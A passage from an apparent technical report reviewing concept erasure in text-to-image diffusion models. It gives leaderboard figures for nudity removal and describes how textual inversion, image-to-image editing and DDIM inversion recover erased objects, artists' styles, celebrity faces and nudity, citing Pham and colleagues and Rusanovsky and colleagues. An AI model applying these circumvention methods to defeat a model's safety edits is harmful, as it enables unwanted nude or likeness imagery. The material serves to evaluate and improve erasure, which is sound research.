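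The project also publishes results for the removal of nudity. The table gives the figures from Eval-Learn's *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* as of July 2026, two months before the paper. The three percentages are the shares of pictures in which the detector still found nudity. Lower is better for these and for FID, while a higher CLIP score means that pictures match their prompts more closely.

| Technique | What it changes | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
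|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Weights | 0% | 0% | 8% | 157.9 | 25.5 |
| MACE | Weights | 4% | 0% | 8% | 133.2 | 26.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Sampling | 2% | 0% | 0% | 133.4 | 25.8 |
| UCE | Weights | 6% | 10% | 8% | 129.7 | 27.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | Weights | 6% | 0% | 25% | 126.2 | 25.8 |
| SAFREE | Sampling | 16% | 10% | 33% | 133.6 | 26.3 |
| SAeUron | Sampling | 10% | 0% | 17% | 196.1 | 24.8 |
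| CoGFD | Weights | 16% | 10% | 50% | 129.9 | 25.5 |
| ESD | Weights | 0% | 0% | 0% | 242.1 | 21.4 |
| Ablating Concepts | Weights | 20% | 20% | 50% | 126.8 | 26.1 |
| TraSCE | Sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 231.0 | 16.7 |
| Concept Steerers | Sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 236.6 | 15.6 |

ESD, TraSCE and Concept Steerers let nothing through in any of the three tests, but they also have the three worst FIDs and the three lowest CLIP scores. A model that has lost most of its ability to draw will pass a test for nudity. *Concepts*, a guide to the Eval-Learn library, likewise treats perfect erasure with a collapsed CLIP score as a bad result. Safe Latent Diffusion combines robustness with good quality, but a user who runs the model locally can skip it.

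The list above follows the leaderboard, which ranks the techniques by a combined score for safety and quality. I wouldn't read much into that order, and I don't think a developer choosing a technique should either.

The I2P scores move in steps of 2 percentage points, the Ring-A-Bell scores in steps of 10 and the MMA-Diffusion scores in steps of about 8, which suggests samples of roughly 50, 10 and 12 pictures. If so, the difference between 0% and 8% on MMA-Diffusion is a single picture. A model that failed on a quarter of all such prompts would still pass ten in a row about once in 18 attempts. The FIDs also suggest small samples, because they are about ten times as high as those in the original papers and FID tends to rise when the sample is small. The leaderboard also has no column for P4D and no row for the unmodified model.

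Pham and colleagues' results for ESD are another reason for caution. With three sets of prompts from Ring-A-Bell, Pham and colleagues found nudity in 61% to 66% of the pictures, compared with 0% on the leaderboard. Picture quality was heavily damaged in the leaderboard's results, which suggests that its version of ESD erased far more aggressively.

### Training on more than one word

Pham and colleagues argue that methods such as ESD and UCE fail partly because they represent a concept by one keyword. Their alternative, Diversified Unlearning, is an addition to existing methods. It typically replaces the keyword with 20 prompts that put the concept in different contexts, and pairs each with a prompt that puts a substitute in the same context. To remove cassette players, one prompt might describe a cassette player on a stage floor during band practice, and its partner some other device in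 the same place. With k for the context, c for the concept and a for the substitute, the general form of the loss is

L = E[ ‖ε_θ′(k + c) − ε_θ(k + a)‖² ]

θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the new ones, and k + c means a prompt that contains both k and c. The context is the same on both sides, so training mainly changes what the model does with the concept. A language model writes the prompts. The researchers generate several pictures from each prompt and keep the prompt only if a recognition model reliably finds the concept in them.

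This doesn't work well for UCE, which would also erase the contexts, such as waving or smiling. Pham and colleagues instead mix the concept's own embedding with that of a related phrase in a ratio of 0.999 to 0.001. A larger share of the related phrase barely improved erasure and did more damage to the model's images of other celebrities.

Their main result comes from erasing ten celebrities together. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compared each picture with a reference photograph and rated the likeness from 0 to 4, which the researchers converted to a percentage. With the added contexts, the average fell from 11.8% to 5.5% for ESD and from 4.5% to 2.8% for UCE. Three newer methods, AP, AGE and ACE, improved by 33% to 55%. Pham and colleagues summarise the gain as roughly 50%, which is fair for most of the methods, though it relies on one model's ratings of faces.

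The explanation is less certain for UCE. When Pham and colleagues mixed random noise instead of a related phrase into the embedding, the likeness score was almost the same, at 2.9%, and the model preserved other celebrities better. With UCE, the benefit may therefore come from slightly blurring the target rather than from describing the concept more fully.

They also erased five objects together: a French horn, a church, a parachute, a garbage truck and a cassette player. The next table gives the percentage of pictures in which the object was missing from a classifier's five best guesses, so higher is better.

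| Prompt | ESD, keyword | ESD, contexts | UCE, keyword | UCE, mixed embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 93.4 | 69.2 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| Object in a scene | 64.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 90.8 |
| Close-up | 77.4 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 90.0 |
| Middle distance | 69.8 | 81.0 | 90.0 | 91.8 |
| Long distance | 72.2 | 88.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Average | 75.4 | 82.1 | 88.7 | 90.5 |

Ordinary ESD removed the object well when the prompt gave only its name, which closely resembles the training prompt, but much less well when the prompt added a scene. A version trained on prompts with context did better in every scene, but the object still appeared in almost a third of the pictures when the prompt gave only its name. A developer would presumably want both kinds of prompt in the training set.

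The effect on other objects also depends on the method. Contexts helped ESD preserve them much better, with the classifier's five best guesses including the correct object in 91% of pictures, up from 63%. For ACE, the figure fell from 75% to 57%. Results for artistic styles improved little, possibly because the training prompts asked for subjects that the artist had never painted. Very detailed contexts also weakened erasure because the scene crowded out the concept.

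Against the Ring-A-Bell prompts, contexts reduced ESD's failure rate from 61–66% to 22–37%. They made AGE slightly worse.

Deliberate rewording remained a problem. Pham and colleagues erased the video game character Mario and then used a prompt that described his appearance and surroundings without naming him. Adding contexts raised the likeness score from 48.5% to 59.1% for ESD and from 77.3% to 84.6% for UCE. AP and AGE improved, but AP still scored 33.8%. The 20 training prompts for Mario varied what he was doing but kept using his name, so they covered many more scenes but hardly any ways to describe him without naming him.

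## Steering with a learned word: textual inversion

Textual inversion takes a few photographs of something and produces a new word for it, which the user can then include in any prompt. This helps when the thing is hard to describe. For example, if a potter wants pictures of one particular mug, with a crooked handle and a blue glaze that runs down one side, the prompt "a mug" gives her a different mug, and a longer description gets her only a little closer. Researchers developed the technique for this kind of personalisation, but others later found that it often brings back a concept that a developer has erased.

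### Learning a word from a few pictures

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced the method in the same month as Stable Diffusion's release. They used an earlier model by Rombach and colleagues, but the method doesn't depend on the details of that model and works the same way in Stable Diffusion. For the potter's mug, it goes as follows:

1. She takes three to five photographs of the mug against different backgrounds, so that the mug is the main thing they have in common.
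2. She chooses a placeholder, a made-up word, written here as S\*. The software adds S\* to the text encoder's lookup table and gives it the vector of an ordinary word, "mug", as a starting point.
3. The program encodes one of the photographs into a latent, mixes in some noise, and picks a neutral sentence such as "a photo of S\*".
4. The frozen model predicts the noise, with that sentence as the prompt.
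5. The program calculates how each number in the vector for S\* affected the error, and adjusts the vector slightly to reduce it. Nothing else changes.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat. Gal and colleagues repeated them 5,000 times, which took about two hours on two graphics processors.

As a formula, the program looks for

v\* = arg min_v E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(v))‖² ]

Here c(v) is the text encoder's output for the sentence when S\* has the vector v, and "arg min" means the v that gives the smallest average error. The model's original training used the same loss to adjust the weights θ, but textual inversion keeps θ fixed and adjusts only v.

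In the earlier example, the network should return −0.5 for one number of the latent. Suppose it returns −0.3 when S\* still has the vector for "mug". The squared error is 0.04. If a small change to the vector moves the prediction to −0.45, the error falls to 0.0025, and the program keeps changing the vector in that direction. A change that helps with the blue glaze reduces the error for every photograph, so it lowers the average more than a change that only helps with the tablecloth in one of them.

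The vector is tiny compared with the model. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 it has 768 numbers, which take up about 3 kilobytes. CompVis puts the U-Net at 860 million weights and the text encoder at 123 million, so the model has over a million weights for each number in the vector. Even the latent of a single picture has about 21 times as many numbers, so the vector is far too small to hold copies of the photographs. It works more like a very precise description, which the model turns into a picture using what it learned about handles and glazes in training.

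Gal and colleagues compared learned words with captions that paid annotators wrote from four pictures of an object, using up to 12 or up to 30 words. The captions usually covered the object's most obvious features but missed details such as the colour pattern of a teapot, which images made with the learned word reproduced better. The learned word also worked in new sentences, such as one asking for an oil painting of the object. The method could also learn a style from several paintings. It did less well with exact shapes, and it couldn't place two learned objects side by side.

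Gal and colleagues also foresaw that people could misuse the method to copy an artist's style without consent or make more convincing fake pictures of private individuals. They didn't consider the fakes a real concern in 2022 because the likenesses were too weak.

### A vector where no word lies

The text encoder's lookup table holds about 49,000 tokens, each a point in 768-dimensional space. A typed prompt can only use those points. Textual inversion moves the learned word's vector in small steps in whatever direction reduces the error, and the loss has no term that keeps the vector close to a real word.

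How useful the learned word is depends on how far its vector moves from those of real words. When Gal and colleagues kept the vector close to real words, S\* combined well with the rest of the prompt, but the pictures lost some details of the object. When they let it move farther away, the likeness improved, but the pictures often didn't reflect the other words. Using two or three vectors for one object barely improved the likeness and made the pictures harder to edit. In a test using between one and 25 photographs of a sculpture, about five worked best, because larger sets moved the vector farther from real words for little gain in likeness.

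*Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that learned vectors often have a length (the square root of the sum of their squared numbers) above 20, compared with about 0.4 for vocabulary words. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that in a variant based on CLIP, the learned vector was over 50 times as long as those of ordinary attribute words. It also pointed in a different direction, so shortening it would not turn it into an ordinary word.

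The length explains why the model can ignore the rest of the prompt. Each layer of the text encoder adds a correction to a word's vector, based on the words before it. The size of this correction is limited, so the other words hardly affect a very long vector. For example, a correction of length 1 can make a vector of length 0.4 point in any direction, but it turns a vector of length 20 by less than 3 degrees.

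ESD and UCE erase concepts using text that the developer chose, but a learned vector can lie far from all of that text. In the earlier UCE example, the embedding (1, 1) still gave the value that "airplane" had given before the edit. A program can find such an embedding by starting from "airplane" and moving in small steps in whichever direction increases the output fastest. If no word has that embedding, people who test the edited model by typing prompts won't find it.

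A concept can also have several such places. In experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.4, *SuMa* (2025) repeatedly learned a vector for a concept, erased it, and learned another for the same concept. The vectors from the first four rounds still carried much of the concept. By the fifth round, the faces of particular people had probably gone, and golf balls and Van Gogh's style were nearly gone, while other concepts still left traces. But erasing the first three vectors, along with every mixture of them, also disabled the later ones.

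### A test of seven erasure methods

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) were the first to systematically test erasure with learned words. (The 2026 paper by Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, discussed above, is a separate work.) They tested all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of up to 19 September 2023, including negative prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion, ESD, Ablating Concepts and UCE.

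The other two also change the model's weights. Selective Amnesia trains the model to draw something else when given the concept's name, such as clowns in place of an actor, and penalises changes to weights that matter for other pictures. Forget-Me-Not trains the model until its cross-attention to the concept's word is very low.

The test, which Pham and colleagues call Concept Inversion, applies textual inversion to a model after erasure, using pictures of the erased concept. They assume that the tester has the model's weights, knows which erasure method the developer used, can find example pictures with an image search, and has a fair amount of computing power. The tester may not change the weights, because anyone who could would be able to train the concept back in.

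This last rule makes the test more informative about the model, because any picture must come from the erased weights and one added vector, but less realistic, because someone trying to misuse the model would have no reason to follow it. In the version of the paper published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the method is of limited practical use as an attack. That is true for most hosted services, where users can't supply their own vectors, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can supply them.

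For objects, Pham and colleagues used ten easily recognised classes, including parachutes, churches and French horns. For each class, they generated 500 images from the object's name and 500 from the learned word, then counted how often an image classifier's top prediction was correct. The unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 77.9% when the prompt named the object. The table gives the averages after erasure.

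| Method | What it changes | Object's name | Learned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Weights | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | Weights | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | Weights | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Weights | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | Weights | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | Sampling | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Negative prompt | Sampling | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Average of all seven | | 9.89% | 57.94% |

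Learned words also brought back artists' styles. Fifty people each gave 96 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how confident they were that a picture matched the style of five real works by the artist. The average rating was 1.31 when the prompt named the artist and 3.7 when it used the learned word. For the faces of two well-known actors, learned words raised the success rate, as measured by an automatic detector, from 8% to about two-thirds.

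The overall average for objects includes two methods that don't change the model's weights, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. Ordinary textual inversion failed against both, so Pham and colleagues needed a test tailored to each. The concept's return under these methods is weak evidence about safety fine-tuning. For the five methods that do change the weights, the average rose from 3.5% to 50%. That increase is still large, but these figures are more relevant to a developer of an open-weight model than the overall ones.

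The 2024 version of the paper gives different averages for objects, 13.68% and 68.8%. It describes them as covering all the methods, but they match the averages of only the four methods in its main table, two of which work during sampling. It also gives 3.85 for the recovered styles.

Results varied a lot between objects. Parachutes came back in at least 77% of pictures, whichever method had erased them. After UCE had erased golf balls, the classifier recognised them in 18.6% of pictures made with the learned word, compared with 96.2% from the original model. After erasure with Forget-Me-Not, the learned word failed completely to bring back churches and English springer spaniels, and failed almost completely for chain saws. In the test for nudity, the learned word had little effect on Selective Amnesia, with the average number of exposed body parts rising from 2.5 to 5.

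The paper's claim that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented" is therefore too strong. But Pham and colleagues report that the resistant models also drew unrelated things badly, as ESD did on the leaderboard in the previous section.

Pham and colleagues suspect that erasure methods mostly act as input filters, which suppress a concept only when certain inputs ask for it. In the 2024 version, they put this in terms of probability. Let P(x|y) be the probability that the model draws a French horn, x, when it receives the input y. Current methods reduce this probability for the inputs that the developer chose. Ideally, a developer would reduce the overall probability

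P(x) = Σ P(x|y)P(y)

where P(y) is how often users enter y, but nobody can calculate this sum in practice.

Even if someone could, a low total wouldn't rule out a learned vector that still produces the concept. Suppose one input in a million is a vector that produces a French horn every time. It adds only 0.000001 to P(x), so a developer could push the total very low and leave that vector working. Pham and colleagues suggest searching for inputs that bring the concept back and training the model against them, taking care not to damage other pictures.

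### Did the knowledge remain, or did the vector bring it in?

One objection to this test is that the vector may supply everything the erased model needs to draw a French horn, in which case the pictures wouldn't show that the model had retained anything about French horns. Textual inversion is designed to add things that a model hasn't learned. The potter's mug was in none of the training pictures, but the model can draw it using a vector learned from a few photographs.

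The answer also affects whether developers should remove pictures from the training data. If a vector can bring in any concept, there is little point in removing them, because a user could always put the concept back. If it can only use what the model has learned, cleaner training data should help. Pham and colleagues raised this problem themselves and ran two experiments on it.

In the first, they used ordinary textual inversion to teach Stable Diffusion 1.4 four film characters. A search of LAION-5B had found many pictures of Sonic the Hedgehog and Miles Morales, few or none of Gwen Stacy in her Spider-Verse costume, and none of Spider-Man 2099, whose film came out after the dataset was collected. The method worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 than for the other two.

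The second experiment was better controlled. Pham and colleagues trained two small diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One was trained on all ten digits and the other on every digit except zero. Textual inversion was worse at producing zeros with the model trained without them. The models differed only in their training data, so the gap in results probably comes from what they had learned.

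Both experiments suggest that the vector alone can't supply everything, even for characters that should be fairly easy to learn. A model that can draw Miles Morales has already learned much of what Spider-Man 2099 requires, such as a tight costume and a mask with large eyes, but a few example pictures still weren't enough.

But the evidence is thin. Pham and colleagues present both results as pictures, without scores, so we can't tell how large the difference was. Four characters are also a small sample, and the model may have had trouble with the last two for other reasons, such as their resemblance to other versions of Spider-Man.

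The digit experiment leaves a different gap, because a model trained on nine digits has little from which to build a zero. Stable Diffusion has seen trumpets, coiled tubes and polished brass, so a vector might get it to produce a reasonable French horn even if it had never seen one. The matching experiment would compare a Stable Diffusion model that had French horns erased with a copy trained from scratch without them, but few research groups could afford that training run.

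The scores show that the learned vector adds something. After ESD had erased churches, the learned word produced a recognisable church in 87.4% of pictures, compared with 79.6% for the original model given the word "church". People also rated the recovered styles higher than the original model's imitations. The example pictures probably convey a concept more clearly than its name does. We therefore can't treat 60.1% after erasure as a measure of how much of the original 77.9% survived.

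A fairer comparison would also run textual inversion on the unmodified model, with the same example pictures. Pham and colleagues did this, using CLIP to score how closely the results resembled the examples, and found that the erased models did about as well as the original. They don't give the same comparison for the object classifier. Gal and colleagues warned that CLIP mainly compares what pictures depict and is less sensitive to exact shapes, which makes it a fairly lenient measure of resemblance.

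Pham and colleagues also moved learned vectors in the other direction, from erased models to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. For four of the methods, a vector for Van Gogh's style learned on the erased model made the original model produce images in his style. This fits the 2024 explanation that the vector already worked in the original model and erasure suppressed the artist's name without affecting the vector. It fits less well with their 2023 interpretation that erasure had moved the concept to a different place among the embeddings, because a vector from that new place should not produce his style in the original model.

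This result makes it less likely that the vector works because of some oddity that fine-tuning created. It doesn't show whether the vector itself supplied the style. A vector that encoded thick, swirling brushstrokes in enough detail would work in both models, whether or not the erased model had retained anything specific to Van Gogh.

*PROBE* (2026), which applies textual inversion to video models, warns that the vector may represent things that appear alongside a concept instead of the concept itself. A vector for French horns might mainly represent concert halls and people in black suits. Such surroundings can also mislead image classifiers, so a correct guess is weaker evidence than it seems that the vector represents the concept. *PROBE* adds a second loss term that ties the result to the original concept's structure in space and time.

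This matters a great deal for claims about what erasure can achieve, but little for whether a downloaded model can still produce a certain picture, because the picture appears either way. Co-author Chinmay Hegde said in an announcement by NYU Tandon, the researchers' engineering school, that once a model has reliably learned a concept, it is "virtually impossible to fully excise" it. Evidence from seven methods, all from a single year, can't establish that. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) also used textual inversion as a probe, and found that UCE and ESD-x were highly vulnerable to it, while a few other methods, including STEREO, largely resisted it.

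Hegde's practical advice has better support. He argued that making a model incapable of producing bad content means changing its training rather than repairing it afterwards. The experiments with characters and digits support this, because textual inversion did badly with things that the model had hardly seen. But the results for Stable Diffusion 2 suggest that filtering the training data doesn't guarantee this either.

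## Steering with a starting picture: image-to-image

An illustrator who wants to turn a pencil sketch of a harbour into a watercolour would need a very long prompt to describe where every boat is. A learned word could capture what the boats look like, but not where they are. With image-to-image, she gives the model the sketch, which enters the process as a latent without passing through the text encoder.

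### Adding noise part of the way

Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, introduced the simplest form of the technique a year before Stable Diffusion's release. It needs no extra training, because it uses an ordinary diffusion model and only changes where denoising starts. In Stable Diffusion, it works as follows:

1. The encoder compresses the sketch into a latent, z_0.
2. The program chooses a noise level and mixes that much random noise into the latent.
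3. The model removes the noise in steps from that level down, following the prompt "a watercolour of a harbour".
4. The decoder turns the result into a picture.

Step 2 uses the same formula as training:

z_t = √ā_t · z_0 + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

At a noise level where ā_t = 0.81, the latent keeps √0.81 = 0.9 of the sketch's signal, and the noise has a weight of √0.19, or about 0.44. At ā_t = 0.25, it keeps 0.5 of the signal, and the noise has a weight of about 0.87. If one number in the sketch's latent is 1.0 and the noise added to it is −0.5, that number becomes 0.68 at the first level and 0.07 at the second.

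At ā_t = 0.25, the noise at a single position is typically larger than the sketch's contribution, but a large shape survives because it covers many of the latent's thousands of numbers. Suppose a boat's hull fills a block of 64 positions, all with the value 1.0. The hull contributes 0.5 to every position. The noise has a typical size of 0.87 at each position, but it differs from one position to the next, so averaging over the block reduces it to 0.87 / √64, or about 0.11. The hull is still easy to find, but a rope one position wide is lost. Partial noising therefore removes fine detail before it removes the layout, and the model fills in new detail as it denoises.

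Meng and colleagues used no text. Their models each drew one kind of picture, such as bedrooms, churches or faces, so the choice of model set the general subject, as a prompt can now. Users painted a few coloured strokes, and the model turned them into a realistic room. In paired comparisons with four systems based on GANs, an earlier type of image generator, paid raters found the new method's bedrooms more realistic 80% to 98% of the time. The bedrooms also stayed closer to the strokes, with an average distance of 32.6 compared with 53.8 for the best of the other systems.

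### The strength setting

Programs for running Stable Diffusion usually call the amount of noise "strength" and give it a value between 0 and 1. At 0, the user gets the starting picture back, apart from small losses in the autoencoder. At 1, almost nothing of the picture remains and the model works from the prompt alone. With 50 steps and a strength of 0.6, the program skips the first 20 steps and runs the other 30. Under Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, a strength just under 0.2 gives ā_t = 0.81, and a strength just over 0.5 gives ā_t = 0.25.

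Strength also determines how much the prompt can change the picture. The early steps settle the composition and the late ones the details. At a strength of 0.2, the prompt affects only the last ten steps, so the illustrator's harbour might get some colour but would still look like a pencil drawing. At 0.5, she could expect a watercolour with the boats roughly where she drew them, and at 0.9, a watercolour of a different harbour.

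Meng and colleagues described this as a trade-off between realism and faithfulness. As they added more noise, the results looked more like real photographs and less like the strokes. They also proved that, with high probability, the distance between the result and the starting picture stays below a limit that grows with the noise. Noise settings from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable stroke paintings. A plain white picture needs much more noise because it is far from any real photograph, and the result then looks little like it.

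Image-to-image also works with newer models that use flow matching, but these mix the picture and noise linearly, as (1 − t) · z_0 + t · ε. When the picture has a weight of 0.5, the noise therefore also has a weight of 0.5, rather than 0.87 as in older diffusion models.

### Running the sampler backwards

Random noise can overwrite things the user wanted to keep, so an edit meant to change a dog's collar in a photograph may also change the dog. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) write in *M-ErasureBench* that researchers developed inversion because of this problem. Inversion finds a starting latent from which the model will reproduce a particular picture.

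Inversion relies on a sampler called DDIM (for "denoising diffusion implicit models"), which adds no fresh noise along the way. The same starting latent and prompt always give the same picture, so it makes sense to try to retrace the path. At each step, DDIM first uses the predicted noise ε_θ to estimate the clean latent, then mixes that estimate with the same predicted noise at the next level:

estimate = (z_t − √(1 − ā_t) · ε_θ) / √ā_t

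z_next = √ā_next · estimate + √(1 − ā_next) · ε_θ

Normal sampling moves to a less noisy level at each step. Inversion starts from the picture's latent and uses the same two lines to move to noisier levels.

If a number is 0.5 at a level where ā_t = 0.64, and the network predicts noise of −0.5, the estimate is (0.5 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 1.0. At the next noisier level, with ā = 0.36, the number becomes 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2. If the network also predicts −0.5 on the way back, the sampler returns exactly to 0.5. But the network now receives 0.2 at a different noise level and might predict −0.45, in which case the sampler arrives at 0.477. According to *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025), such errors accumulate at every step and make the reconstruction imperfect. Later methods correct each step several times before moving on.

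The latent at the end of this process may look like static, but it still determines the whole picture. Mixing in random noise up to the same level would leave almost nothing of the picture, but inversion, as *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (2026) explains, uses the model's predicted noise instead. An editor can then run the sampler forwards with a changed prompt, such as "a dog with a red collar", and keep most of the original photograph.

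### Filling gaps and following instructions

With inpainting, the user marks an area of a picture and the model redraws only that area. An ordinary diffusion model can do this if, after each sampling step, the program overwrites everything outside the marked area with the original picture, noised to the current level. Meng and colleagues included a similar option. Developers have also trained special inpainting models, which receive the visible part of the picture and the outline of the marked area as additional inputs.

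The prompt describes what should fill the gap, but the surroundings also influence the result. If a photograph of an orchestra has a gap in front of a brass player, the prompt "a concert" may be enough to produce an instrument there. Researchers also use such completions to test whether a model can still produce a concept that was supposed to be erased, as a later section describes.

Other models learn to edit from instructions. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Black Forest Labs. A user gives it a photograph and an instruction such as "it's now snowing". The model encodes the photograph into a sequence of tokens and places them next to the tokens of the new picture, with a marker that keeps the two apart. The new picture starts from pure noise, and attention layers let the model draw on both the photograph and the instruction at every step. Since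 the model adds no noise to the photograph, the user has no strength to set. The model instead learns how much of the photograph to keep by training on millions of examples that pair a starting picture and an instruction with the desired result.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* announces an open-weight version with 12 billion parameters that only edits pictures and can run on consumer hardware. This report later covers the company's efforts to make it safe, along with those of other developers.

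| Variant | How the picture enters | Where denoising starts | Where text acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial noising | As a latent mixed with random noise | At the level set by the strength | In the remaining steps |
| DDIM inversion | As a latent computed by running the sampler backwards | At the highest noise level | During inversion and again in every sampling step |
| Inpainting | As fixed surroundings | Usually from pure noise inside the gap | Mainly inside the gap |
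| Instruction editing | As extra tokens beside the new picture | From pure noise | In every step, as a description of the change |

### Why erasure aimed at words can miss a picture

Suppose a developer has erased "airplane" from a model, and a user gives the model a photograph of an airplane on a runway with the prompt "a watercolour". The latent already encodes the photograph's layout and content, so the prompt only has to supply the style, and it contains no word the developer tried to suppress.

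The edit may have no effect here, and UCE is the clearest example. It is designed to leave the model's response to other words unchanged, so with "a watercolour" as the prompt, the edited model's predictions should be close to the original's, whatever the latent contains. ESD and Ablating Concepts may affect other prompts more, but neither requires training on latents made from photographs of airplanes.

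Denoising also makes the concept hard to suppress at low noise levels. At ā_t = 0.81, the latent still contains nine-tenths of the airplane's signal. To predict the noise well, the network has to separate clean edges and even surfaces from random speckle, but it hardly needs to recognise an airplane. A network that failed to preserve the airplane would probably be poor at removing noise from other pictures too.

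At higher strength, the model has to fill in more of the picture from what it has learned. At ā_t = 0.25, it has to redraw the windows and engines, and an erased model might turn the same grey shape into a bus or a whale. Putting "airplane" in the prompt can also backfire, since ESD trained the model to steer away from airplanes when it receives that word. A starting picture therefore doesn't always get around erasure. But with inverted latents, Weng and colleagues found the erased concept in more than 90% of pictures in their hardest setting.

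### Reproducing a picture and inventing one

A serious objection to counting these results as failures of erasure is that if the user supplies the airplane, its appearance in the output doesn't show that the model could have drawn one unaided. The same doubt arose with learned words, but it is stronger here because the starting latent is a compressed copy of the picture, whereas a word vector is too small to hold a copy.

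Inversion makes the problem worse, because retracing a path depends more on the network's consistency than on what it has learned. A network that always predicts noise of 0 has learned nothing, but it would reproduce every picture perfectly. With this network, inversion would take the earlier example's 0.5 to 0.375 at the next level, and sampling would return it to exactly 0.5. Real models also reproduce pictures unlike those they were trained on. *Accelerating Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems through Shortcut Sampling* (2023) reports that inverting low-quality pictures gives results that are faithful to the input but unrealistic.

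The error of a reconstruction does carry some information about what a model tends to draw, though. *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2023) found that diffusion models reconstruct generated pictures more accurately than real photographs, and used the difference to detect generated ones.

The objection also affects how much the route matters in practice, because someone who puts in a photograph of an airplane and gets the same photograph back has gained nothing. If a few grey strokes produce a convincing airplane, the user has a new picture, and the model must have supplied the rivets and reflections. Coarse starting pictures would therefore test an erased model's remaining abilities better than exact reconstructions do.

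### Are the latents ordinary?

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024; final version presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025), Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues tried to answer the objection by looking at the latent as well as the picture. Stable Diffusion starts each new picture from random noise, so they reasoned that a model has forgotten churches for practical purposes if it can produce one only from a latent that a random number generator would never produce. If a church comes from a latent as likely as those behind ordinary pictures, the model can still generate churches.

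They tested nine erasure methods, including ESD, UCE, Ablating Concepts, Forget-Me-Not and AdvUnlearn, on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The six concepts were churches, garbage trucks, parachutes, tench (a freshwater fish), Van Gogh's style and nudity, although not every method was available for every concept. In this white-box test, they used the ReNoise inversion method to find a latent for each picture of an erased concept, ran the erased model from that latent, and compared the result with the original picture.

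They measured the quality of the copy with PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which rises as the difference between two pictures shrinks. They counted 25 decibels or more as high quality. At 25 decibels, the typical error in a colour value is about 14 on a scale from 0 to 255.

For the latent, they calculated the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when random noise is more likely to take those values. With k for the number of values in the latent, it is

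NLL(z) = (k/2) · log(2π) + ½ · Σ z_i²

The negative log-likelihood of random latents with 16,384 values averages about 23,250, with a standard deviation of only about 91. An unusually low negative log-likelihood is also a bad sign. A latent made entirely of zeros has the lowest possible, about 15,000, but gives a poor picture because the model wasn't trained on anything like it.

Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions. They measured how far the values for pictures of the erased concept lay from those of random noise, and divided this by the same distance for ordinary photographs from COCO. A ratio near 1 means that the concept's latents are about as close to random noise as those of ordinary photographs. A high ratio would mean that erasure had made the concept's latents unlikely to occur as random noise. Their invented example of successful erasure has a ratio of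 43.

None of the erased models came close to that. The highest ratio reported in the main text was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD. The table gives the results from the appendix to the 2024 version for the five concepts other than nudity, where the pattern was similar. "Recognised" is the percentage of reconstructions in which a classifier found the concept, and the columns for erased models show the range across methods.

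| Concept | Recognised: original | Recognised: erased | PSNR: original | PSNR: erased | Ratio: original | Ratio: erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 96% | 96% | 28.7 | 28.7–28.8 | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 |
| Garbage truck | 82% | 80–86% | 29.0 | 28.9–29.0 | 1.98 | 1.05–1.98 |
| Parachute | 96% | 94–98% | 32.5 | 32.3–32.5 | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 |
| Tench | 78% | 76–78% | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 |
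| Van Gogh | 88% | 88% | 27.6 | 27.3–27.6 | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 |

Erasure changed almost nothing by these measures. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the models retain erased concepts, and suggest that removing a concept completely may be intractable.

They also looked for several latents for the same picture. For each concept, they took five pictures and started searches for each one from at least ten unrelated photographs. The latents they found were far apart, but each still gave a recognisable version of the target. This suggests that a developer couldn't stop the model from producing a picture by blocking a single latent for it. However, some of the variety may come from the autoencoder, because the search first looks for different latents that decode to nearly the same picture, and erasure doesn't change the decoder.

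Erasure may also have had some effect in this second test. For churches, the ratio was 4.47 after ESD, compared with 2.94 for the original model, and for Van Gogh it was 6.57 compared with 4.89. I wouldn't put much weight on either difference, because there were only five pictures per concept.

### What the likelihood test can miss

The close match between erased and original models could mean that erasure left the concept intact, or that the test result hardly depends on what a model has learned about the concept.

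The PSNR scores point towards the second explanation. For churches, the scores of all seven erased models and the original are within 0.05 decibels of one another, although the erasure methods change the weights in very different ways. The autoencoder probably accounts for much of the remaining error. When Batifol and colleagues passed 4,096 photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder alone, the average PSNR was 25.0 decibels. The pictures were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but high reconstruction quality may be weak evidence of what the diffusion model knows about churches.

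The ratio has a weakness too, because a value near 1 is supposed to indicate remembering but can't establish it by itself. The useless network that always predicts 0 would turn every picture into a latent close to zero. The latents of churches and COCO photographs would then be about equally far from ordinary noise, so a model that had learned nothing would get a ratio near 1.

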